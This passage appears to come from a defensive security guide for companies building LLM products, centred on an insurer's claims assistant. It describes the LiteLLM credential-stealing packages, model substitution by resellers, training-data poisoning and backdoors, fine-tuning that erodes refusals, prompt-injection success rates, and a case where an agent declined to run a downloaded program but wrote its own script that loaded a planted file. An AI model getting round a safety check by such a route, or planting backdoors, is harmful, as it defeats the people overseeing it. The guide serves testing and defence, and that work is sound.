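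Checks for unusual replies can miss an altered tool call that still fits the expected format, according to *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026). The paper proposes that the provider sign the parts of each reply that determine an action. Signing the entire reply would cause false alarms, because honest gateways often reformat messages. The application would also record which routes should carry signatures, so that an attacker couldn't bypass the check by removing them. A builder can't adopt this defence until the provider produces the signatures. Until then, a builder with sensitive tool calls can avoid outside gateways by connecting directly to the provider or running its own gateway.

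### The LiteLLM compromise

A builder that runs its own gateway still depends on the people who write the software. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway and Python library that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model APIs. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index most Python developers install packages from. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts the library's lifetime downloads at more than 480 million.

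LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a program that appears to have searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and secrets in environment variables (settings the operating system passes to a program). It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but wasn't the company's. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only if a program imported the gateway component.

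The attack probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses that made it possible:

- The build system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran a compromised release of the scanner.
- All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach secrets meant for other steps.
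- That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

The attackers then used the credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source repository, so a builder who reviewed the source would not have detected the attack.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but an NHS Digital alert gives the quarantine time as 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload at 10:39. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and builders should use that wider window.

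Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs) were unaffected, because the image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions. Builders who never chose to install LiteLLM could still be affected if another library installed it without pinning the version. Builders therefore need to pin their indirect dependencies too.

Builders have to keep pinning versions after an incident. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March and now signs its Docker images so customers can verify them. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of its own dependencies. A builder who had waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided both malicious versions. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because waiting leaves a known flaw unpatched.

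Connecting directly to a provider doesn't remove this risk. In May 2026, attackers compromised version 2.4.6 of the Python library for using Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident advises anyone who installed and imported that version to treat every secret on the machine as stolen.

### Stolen API keys

A thief with a builder's API key can run requests at the builder's expense. Depending on the key's permissions, the thief may also be able to read files the builder has stored with the provider or use the builder's fine-tuned models. Gateways are attractive targets because one may hold keys for several providers.

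Code that runs in a customer's browser or on their phone should never contain a key, because the customer can extract it. The insurer should keep keys in a dedicated secret store and give each product its own keys, one for testing and one for live use. Each key should have only the permissions it needs and, where the provider allows it, a spending cap and a list of permitted network addresses. If the claims assistant normally costs 150 euros a day, a daily cap of 300 euros would limit the loss but still allow for a busy day. An attacker could use up the allowance to stop the service, so someone should receive a warning before the product reaches the cap.

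To rotate a key, the insurer creates a new one, moves the product to it, revokes the old one and confirms that requests using the old key fail. After a theft, the insurer should revoke the stolen key immediately, even if this interrupts the service. Before creating a new key, it must remove the attacker's access or move the product to a clean machine, because malware on the old machine could steal the new key too.

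### How a product can receive a different model

A model's name is only a label, and the model behind it can change in several ways.

Some platforms identify a downloadable model by an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account and the platform lets someone else register the same name, a product that still uses the old name may download the new owner's files. A similar problem can occur in a builder's own gateway, which may translate a general label such as "claims-model" into a particular provider's model. Anyone who can edit that setting can redirect every request that uses the label without changing the application.

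A provider may point a short model name to a newer version. Dated identifiers, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, are safer because they specify a particular release, but the builder still has to trust the provider to keep serving that release under that name.

**Dishonest resellers.** *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often at lower prices or in countries where the provider doesn't operate. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared.

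Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three resellers. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a fingerprinting test, which tries to identify a model from its answers. The model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini most closely resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A customer might not notice such a swap by asking a few ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%, although on competition mathematics it scored 3.3% to GPT-4o-mini's 14.4%.

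Some of the 11 failures may be due to mistakes in the test or in the reseller's settings rather than fraud. Four of them matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money has little reason to make that change.

Even established gateways may not deliver what they advertise. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways and found that some silently substituted models, lost earlier parts of the conversation or charged prices that differed from their published ones.

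A substitution matters for security because models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks, as the TicketOracle tests showed. Security tests of the expected model are therefore of little use in judging the security of a product running a different one.

### What fingerprinting can reveal

Fingerprinting works best when the builder can compare a suspect service with the official one. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew which model was answering. LLMmap, which sends selected questions and compares the answers with those of known models, wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. A statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These rates come from only three kinds of substitution, and a substitute more similar to the official model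 would probably be harder to detect.

It is harder to identify a model inside a finished product, where a hidden system prompt also shapes the answers. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, developed a method for this that works as follows:

1. Another model writes a question that suits the service's subject, such as pet care, and should produce a fairly stable answer.
2. The method puts the question to the service and to a set of known candidate models, then compares their answers.
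3. It gives each candidate the first part of the service's answer and compares the candidate's continuation with the rest.
4. It asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question about the service's answer.
5. It adds up the similarities in meaning and wording, and names the candidate with the highest total.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models with 18 different system prompts, and each time it had to identify the model from 27 candidates. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases, compared with 48.1% for the best earlier method under the same conditions. With one question, its success rate was between 56% and 66%. A test costs about $0.04, so a builder can afford to repeat it.

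The method can also trace some altered models to their origin. Li and colleagues tested it on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each at six randomness settings, and it identified the original model in 8 of the 12 cases. To handle models that aren't among the candidates, AdaptPrint can answer "none of these" when the two highest totals are too close. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications.

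Both AdaptPrint and the simpler tests can miss a service that uses several models. AdaptPrint relies on the same model answering throughout a test, so a gateway that routes questions to different models can make its results unreliable. A dishonest reseller could also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. Tests are harder to recognise if they are repeated at irregular times and use questions like those of real customers.

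A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee the expected quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through the resellers and 83.8% through the official API. The scores don't show what caused the gap. Builders should therefore test a service on their own tasks as well as check the model's identity.

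Lin and colleagues suggest further signs to check. A 25-turn conversation can reveal whether the gateway drops early messages or changes models partway through. Some APIs return a system fingerprint, a code that typically changes when the underlying model does, though a dishonest gateway could forge it. Unexpected changes in speed can also suggest a substitution, but a busy server has the same effect. The builder can check the bill by calculating

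expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price.

Many providers charge less for cached tokens, which are repeated parts of a prompt. The gateway supplies the usage figures on the bill, so the builder should count the tokens itself where possible. A wrong bill is a good reason to investigate the gateway, although the builder can't tell from it which model answered.

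### A procedure for protecting the configuration

The insurer could protect the components around its claims assistant as follows:

1. **Restrict write access.** List every person, account and program that can change a prompt, template, stored document, memory, tool description, gateway setting or key. Remove access that nobody needs. The live assistant should be able to read its system prompt but not change it, and the program that searches the retrieval store shouldn't be able to write to it.
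2. **Review and sign changes.** Have a second person approve each change to the instructions, templates, tools, model or gateway routes. Sign the approved version on a separate system, so that an attacker who controls the application can't sign their own changes. Apply the same rule to urgent edits, with a reviewer on call.
3. **Pin versions.** Record the exact version and hash of the gateway software, client libraries and all their dependencies. Use dated identifiers for hosted models and exact revisions for downloaded ones. Wait a few days before installing routine updates.
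4. **Record where stored text came from.** Save the source, writer, time and hash of every document passage and memory. Make it possible to remove everything from one source, including copies in the search index.
5. **Limit and rotate keys.** Give each key an owner, a purpose, a spending limit and an expiry date. Use short-lived credentials where a supplier offers them. Practise replacing every key, because after an incident like LiteLLM's the insurer would have to replace them all at once.
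6. **Compare the running configuration with the approved one.** Have a separate program with read-only access collect the live prompts, templates, tool descriptions, gateway routes, model identifiers, software versions and key permissions. It should compare them with a signed list whenever the assistant starts and every hour after that.

If the comparison finds an unexplained difference, the insurer should turn off automatic payments and send claims to handlers. It should save a copy of the altered file before restoring the approved version, then find out which account made the change. If it only restores the file, the attacker can use the same access to change it again.

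## Choosing between a supplier's model and one trained in-house

A builder worried about gateways, resellers and unannounced model changes may consider training its own model, either a general language model or a small one for a narrow task, such as sorting incoming documents into ten types. It can also run an open-weight model or pay to have a hosted model fine-tuned on its own examples. The table compares these options with an unmodified hosted model.

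| Option | Risks it removes | Risks it leaves | Risks it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | None (the baseline) | Prompt injection, provider's access to data, forced updates and retirement, stolen API keys | None (the baseline) |
| Hosted model, fine-tuned | Some ordinary mistakes on the builder's task | Everything in the row above | Weaker refusals, poisoned training examples |
| Open-weight model run by the builder | Provider's access to data, forced updates and retirement | Prompt injection, hidden flaws from someone else's training | Malicious files, unpatched serving software, loss of the provider's filters |
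| Small in-house model for one task | Provider's access to data, forced updates, injected text and tool calls | Wrong answers that an attacker causes | Poisoned training data, customer records in the training environment |
| General model trained in-house | All dependence on a model provider | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Every risk of training, with less safety training and less knowledge of current attacks |

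Choosing a different model doesn't fix flaws in the builder's own application, as the order-number chatbot showed. Developers' tools can also introduce flaws. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) showed how criminals could make ChatGPT give programmers insecure code by changing the settings of a stolen account or planting a malicious browser extension. In the paper's user study, 17 of 21 participants didn't notice the flaws.

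### Control over data and versions

Confidentiality is a reason to run a model in-house, because a provider can't lose or misuse data that it never receives. It isn't necessarily a reason to train one, since a builder can keep its data on its own computers by running an open-weight model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that customers of a hosted model have to trust the provider to protect their data and to return appropriate answers. A local model is somewhat safer, but it can still misbehave if someone untrustworthy trained it.

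Builders who use a supplier's model don't control when it is retired. OpenAI will shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A builder that has tested its safeguards with a retired model has to repeat the tests on the replacement.

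Fine-tuned hosted models are even less secure, because OpenAI retires them along with their base models. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers can still use managed fine-tuning for Google's and Anthropic's models through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, according to the software company Tessl.

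A private model also gives attackers less opportunity to practise outside the product. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that attacks developed on the public chat version of Llama 2 7B, an old model, worked about 70% of the time on versions the researchers had fine-tuned from it. The advantage of a model trained in-house is modest, though, because some attacks work on many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found attack strategies that worked across several model families.

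### Narrow models with fixed outputs

The case for in-house training is strongest for models that can't write text. Suppose the insurer trains a small model to sort documents into ten types. The model gives each document a score for each type, and the application picks the type with the highest score. A hidden instruction in a document can't make this model leak a policy or request a payment, because the model can't produce a sentence or a tool call. The worst an attacker can do is get a document mislabeled. The insurer can therefore work out the possible damage by checking what the application does with each label, and it should avoid labels such as "approve payment".

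Giving a general model a narrow job doesn't provide the same protection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested 3,000 injections on industrial document tasks, and 65.1% succeeded. Even on customs classification, the most resistant task, 59.0% succeeded. Attacks meant to break the required output format succeeded in 61% to 71% of trials, depending on the task, and attacks meant to falsify the content succeeded in 74% to 97%.

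Training a text-writing model for a single task helps protect it against prompt injection, but less than restricting it to a fixed set of outputs. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), attacks succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old general model, and roughly 10% to 25% of the time against models fine-tuned for one task. The models that did their task best also tended to follow more injected instructions.

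A builder can get much of the benefit of fixed outputs without training a model, by having the application reject any reply from a general model that isn't on a list of labels. Training a small in-house model is then worthwhile only if it is more accurate, costs less or keeps the data more private. Attackers can also fool a small model. Most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated were small classifiers, so the insurer shouldn't release money based on a label alone.

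### What a general in-house model would lack

A general language model trained in-house is still vulnerable to prompt injection, and would probably resist it less well than a leading hosted model. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested simple injections on small open-weight models screening CVs, and the attacks succeeded 85% to 95% of the time on Apertus-8B and at least 93% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. *INFUSE* measured lower rates in its tests of agents, from 10.4% on Qwen3-4B to 29.9% on Llama 3.2 3B. Larger models weren't always safer, as attacks succeeded more often on Qwen2.5-32B than on the 14-billion-parameter version. Most builders have far less money and expertise than the companies behind Llama and Qwen.

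Leading models did better in the public contest that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes. The 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for small models because the tests differed, but the organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models.

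*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a contest that ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners. The organisers gave each leading developer the attacks that had worked on its own models. A company that trains a model alone may learn of a new attack only when someone uses it on the company's product.

Providers also add safeguards around their hosted models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards (*System Card*, 2026). Fable, the version for general use, has stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. These blocks could frustrate a builder of security tools, but other builders get protection against misuse that they would struggle to create themselves.

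Training a model in-house also creates another environment to secure. OWASP notes that software developers can usually test with fake data, while a model has to learn from real and often sensitive data. The insurer would have to copy years of claims into its training environment, where an attacker could use a compromised software library to steal them or alter the model. OWASP recommends separate areas for preparing data and training, each open only to the people who need it. The hash checks for downloaded models are also useful for the builder's own weights.

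### How fine-tuning affects refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 versions, the share of requests the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, but began to set out a plan after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers.

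The type of data mattered most. Of the 90 versions trained on general or coding instructions, 81 crossed the 10-point threshold, compared with 3 of the 48 trained on mathematics problems or medical exam questions. The training method also mattered. Most versions used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Versions with all their parameters retrained did worse, helping with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Repeated runs with the same model and data differed by as much as 26 points, so a builder has to test every version it intends to release.

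Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models had lost the ability to recognise harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless requests using each original model's internal vectors, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in every version, including one that helped with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, the vectors for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. The models still held the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on the answer. A builder that runs an open-weight model might be able to use such a probe to flag harmful requests, although these tests did not include disguised ones.

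The results for narrow data are less reassuring in light of *RefusalGuard* (2026), which reports a substantial loss of safety after training Llama 3.1 8B on the same mathematics problems that Cao and colleagues used. They found almost no change in that model's safety. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement. *RefusalGuard* also proposes a training method that protects the internal structure behind refusals, and this method preserved much more of the model's safety.

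The insurer's past conversations with claimants would resemble general instructions and answers, the riskier kind of training data. Someone who can choose the training examples can also remove refusals deliberately. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) removed them from leading hosted models through fine-tuning services that screen customers' data, so a builder can't rely on that screening. These results all concern refusals and don't show whether fine-tuning also weakens resistance to prompt injection.

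### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor, and needs surprisingly few examples to do it. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment of this kind, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

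One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so in the largest model's 260 billion training tokens their share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than the percentage.

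Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to help with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service. A builder therefore can't count on a large clean dataset to dilute a few poisoned examples.

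The backdoor in the experiment made the model write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, so the result may not hold for more complex ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the safety training that follows. In one set of tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

A poisoned model may not need a trigger phrase, because the task itself can be the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, so that a model asked for a poem, for instance, would include a year or place chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all its versions. When each model was tested in its most vulnerable configuration, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12. The planted words appeared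 in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point, so ordinary quality tests would probably miss the problem.

Sun and colleagues chose creative writing because planted words blend into it, and they expect poisoning to be easier to notice in structured tasks. They also found an easy precaution. Training the model to predict the whole example, including the question, made the attack much less successful than training it to predict only the answer.

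The insurer's document sorter would learn from files claimants wrote, so attackers could supply some of its training data. The risk would be greatest if the insurer automatically retrained the sorter on new uploads, using labels the sorter had assigned. The insurer should instead retrain it on a fixed set of documents with labels checked by staff, and limit how many come from any one customer. It should also keep a separate test set that no customer can add to.

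### How well trained resistance holds up

Providers now train models specifically to resist prompt injection, and these models do much better on fixed tests. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes training GPT-5-Mini to put the builder's instructions ahead of less trusted text. The trained model resisted nearly every attack in an internal test set. Most of the extra protections that had helped the original model no longer helped, and some made the trained model less robust. Builders should therefore remove any protection that no longer helps after a change of model.

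According to the Auton AI News article *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 1 in 35 indirect attacks still succeeded.

In *Learning to Inject* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded 39.6% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, compared with 8.0% for the best fixed attack.

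A product can block every attack in a test its supplier commissioned and still be vulnerable. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of a Claude Code mode in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's approval. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. His web page led the agent to download an archive. The agent refused to run the program inside, but it wrote its own script and ran it in the same folder, where the script loaded a file that Rehberger had planted. Rehberger never told the model to do anything harmful, so training it to ignore hostile instructions might not have helped.

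The security company PromptArmor says the attacks in its *FrontierBreach* have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including a version of Gemini 4. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but they fit the other evidence. David C advises builders to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A leading hosted model is usually the best choice where injection is the main threat, but the application code still needs to enforce the limits on lookups and payments.

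### What the options cost in late 2026

Rescorla puts the cost of training a leading general model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing one is relatively cheap. Staying at the frontier costs far more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

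Renting a supplier's model keeps getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated a fall of 5 to 10-fold a year. These benchmark prices are only a rough guide to what a real product costs to run.

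If the insurer's claims assistant costs 150 euros a day, its annual bill is 54,750 euros. A 13-fold fall would reduce this to about 4,200 euros, and a 4.7-fold fall to about 11,600. To get these savings, the insurer would have to move to newer models and repeat its security tests each time. The cost of testing and of human claims handlers won't fall at the same rate. The bill for the assistant is so small that the insurer could never recover the cost of training a general model by eliminating it.

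Using an open-weight model is more realistic than training one in-house. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. But the builder has to pay staff to secure and update the servers that run the model.

### Questions that lead to one option

A builder can work through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the choice.

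1. **Can the builder list every output the product needs?** If it can, and it has enough reliable examples, it should train a small model. If it has few examples, it should continue with the questions below and have the application reject any output that isn't on the list.
2. **Must the data stay on the builder's own computers, or the model stay unchanged for years?** If so, the builder should run an open-weight model.
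3. **Does a hosted model pass the builder's tests with good instructions and a retrieval store?** If it does, the builder should use it without fine-tuning.
4. **Would training on examples of the task fix the failures?** If so, the builder should fine-tune a hosted model, after checking how long the provider will keep serving it. It should test refusals and resistance to injection after every training run.
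5. **Has every existing model failed, and can the builder pay for both the training and a team to secure it?** Only then does a general in-house model make sense, and few builders will get this far.

The insurer's claims assistant has to answer claimants in its own words, so nobody could list all its possible outputs in advance. The insurer has agreed limits on data storage with its provider, and it can repeat its tests when the provider retires a model. The hosted model passes those tests, so the answer to the third question settles the choice. If the provider refused to limit how long it keeps claimants' data, the insurer could switch to an open-weight model. It should then expect weaker resistance to prompt injection and send every payment to a human handler.

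Suppose a hospital wants software to send each referral letter to one of twelve departments. It has 200,000 old letters and a record of which department treated each patient, and its rules forbid sending the letters to an outside company. The first question leads to a small in-house model. A patient or clinic could still word a letter to reach a department with a shorter queue, so staff should check any letter for which the model's two highest department scores are close, and each department should be able to send a letter back. The model should have no label for rejecting a referral. The small model can't write summaries, so if the hospital later wants a summary of each letter, the second question would lead to an open-weight model, which the hospital should run without tools.

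## Testing before release and monitoring in operation

The insurer chose a hosted model that passes its tests. Those tests have to cover the whole claims assistant, because the worst outcomes in the threat table depend on what the application does with the model's output. Once the assistant is in use, the insurer also needs logs and alerts to detect attacks its testers didn't think of.

### Turning threats into tests

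The threat table describes each harm in general terms, while a tester needs a goal with a checkable outcome. The insurer can set up a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money, then give its testers these goals:

| Threat | Tester's goal | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked policies | Log in as customer A and obtain customer B's policy | A code word planted in B's policy appears in a reply, a note or an outgoing request |
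| False payments | Get a payment that breaks the rules on cover or limits | The test payment record contains it |
| Malicious file | Run code outside the parser's sandbox | A harmless test program creates a file on the server |
| Diverted payment | Send money to an account other than the one on record | The payment record shows a different account |
| Misleading note | Put a false amount or approval in a claim file | The note disagrees with the test documents |
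| False promise | Get the assistant to promise cover that the policy excludes | The reply describes cover in words the application code didn't supply |

Evidence of what the assistant did should come from the payment record, the database or the network log wherever possible. The assistant's reply is unreliable because it can report a payment that the code blocked or leave out a change the assistant made.

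Testers should use every route open to a real attacker, including uploads and the free-text field in the policy record. Vissers and Van hamme found the flaw in Bunq's assistant by sending a small bank transfer. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that the product put transfer descriptions in the prompt.

Testers also need time and information to adapt their attacks, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by adapting theirs. The insurer should give testers the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the filter's settings, since an attacker may extract some of this anyway.

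A separate test can replace the model with a short script that sends the most harmful tool calls the tester can think of, such as lookups of other customers' policies or dozens of payments of 499 euros. This shows what the application code would allow if an attacker fully controlled the model. The code normally treats the same call the same way each time, so the test needs little repetition. If the script can retrieve another customer's policy, the insurer should fix the code before improving the prompt.

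The tests should also include ordinary claims, because an assistant could resist every attack in an invoice by blocking all invoices. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran injection detectors on harmless tool outputs, produced by replaying the correct tool calls for benchmark tasks without a model. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" its highest possible danger score. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs in one benchmark. Because most tasks involve several outputs, it would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks.

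When testers find a successful attack, the builder has to verify that the fix covers more than that one attack. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research did this for auto mode, Claude Code's automatic safety check. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and held back another. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it on the second set. The check caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

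Because of those new misses, the insurer should rerun the whole suite after each fix. It should also rerun it after any change to the model, prompt, chat template, tools, filters or retrieval software, and once a month in case the provider has changed something without notice. Every attack that has ever worked should stay in the suite.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate after a clean result:

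p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were above 26%, ten trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. For 30 or more trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the corresponding upper bound on the failure rate.

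Even 300 trials without a successful attack can't rule out a success rate of 1%, which is enough for a persistent attacker. Builders therefore can't rely on such a test alone if even one successful attack would be unacceptable.

Each trial should start in a new conversation with the memory cleared, unlike those in the TicketOracle experiment. Trials should also be repeated. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) found that models that reason before answering decide whether to follow an injection during the reasoning, not when they first read it, and concluded that testing such agents requires repeated runs. However, ten different attacks are more informative than ten runs of one attack.

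In the test that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they came from only 72 scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. Runs of the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together, and if they always did, the test would be equivalent to 72 trials, with an upper bound of 4.1%.

Both figures apply only to attacks like those in the sample. The testing company, Trajectory Labs, had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the reported results. The attacks still succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding agent. But more runs of the original 72 scenarios would not have revealed the weakness that Johann Rehberger later exploited in auto mode.

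The test also connected every agent to the browser through software that Trajectory Labs wrote, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model, not a complete deployment. Anyone judging a supplier's test should therefore ask how many different attacks it included, how often the testers ran each one, what they knew about the defences, and which parts of the product were present.

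### What to log

When something goes wrong, an investigator has to work out which text reached the model and what the application did next. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. The insurer could keep the following records, most of which OWASP also recommends:

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
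|---|---|
| Full input, including retrieved passages | Where a malicious instruction came from |
| Raw output | What the model produced, since running it again may give a different answer |
| Tool calls with their arguments, results and the identity used | What the assistant did, and for whom |
| Memory writes and their sources | When a false note entered the system |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and filters | Whether a change caused the problem |
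| Refused actions and the rule that stopped each one | What an attacker tried without success |
| A shared session identifier | Which events belong together, including those in the provider's records |

Logging only the assistant's replies would miss many of the actions a model takes on injected instructions. *Grading the Graders* (2026) tested a monitor that looked for unusual responses. When a model carried out an injected instruction without leaving any trace in its text, the monitor detected it only 60% of the time. A log of tool calls would still record actions that don't show in the reply.

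Refused actions can reveal an attack in preparation. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may show the early stages. Suppose one claimant's session produces this log:

| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Look up another customer's policy | Refused: wrong owner |
| 09:06 | Look up the same policy with the number in a different format | Refused: wrong owner |
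| 09:11 | Pay 4,000 euros | Refused: above the limit |
| 09:15 | Pay 499 euros for a type of damage the policy excludes | Refused: not covered |

If the insurer logged only completed actions, it would have no record of these calls. One refusal may result from an honest mistake, such as a mistyped policy number, but four different ones in thirteen minutes justify pausing the session and having someone read the conversation.

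Some models also provide a written account of their reasoning. This account can help in an investigation, but OWASP warns that it is also model output and may not match the computation that produced the action. The insurer should base its conclusions on the inputs and tool calls.

Full logs of the claims assistant would contain addresses, bank details and photographs of people's homes. Privacy law and contracts limit what the insurer may keep and for how long, and a thief who copied the logs would get all of this data. OWASP therefore allows for hashes or summaries in place of some tool arguments. As a starting point, the insurer could keep full conversations for 30 days on a restricted system and a record of the assistant's actions, without the conversation text, for a year.

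It could also replace each account number with a keyed hash, a code that someone can calculate only with a secret key. Investigators could then see that twelve payments went to the same account without learning its number. An ordinary hash would offer less protection because a thief could calculate the hashes of possible account numbers until one matched.

The assistant should be able to add to the log but not change or delete anything in it. Log entries may also contain an attacker's instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation, so a model that summarises the logs should have no access to other systems.

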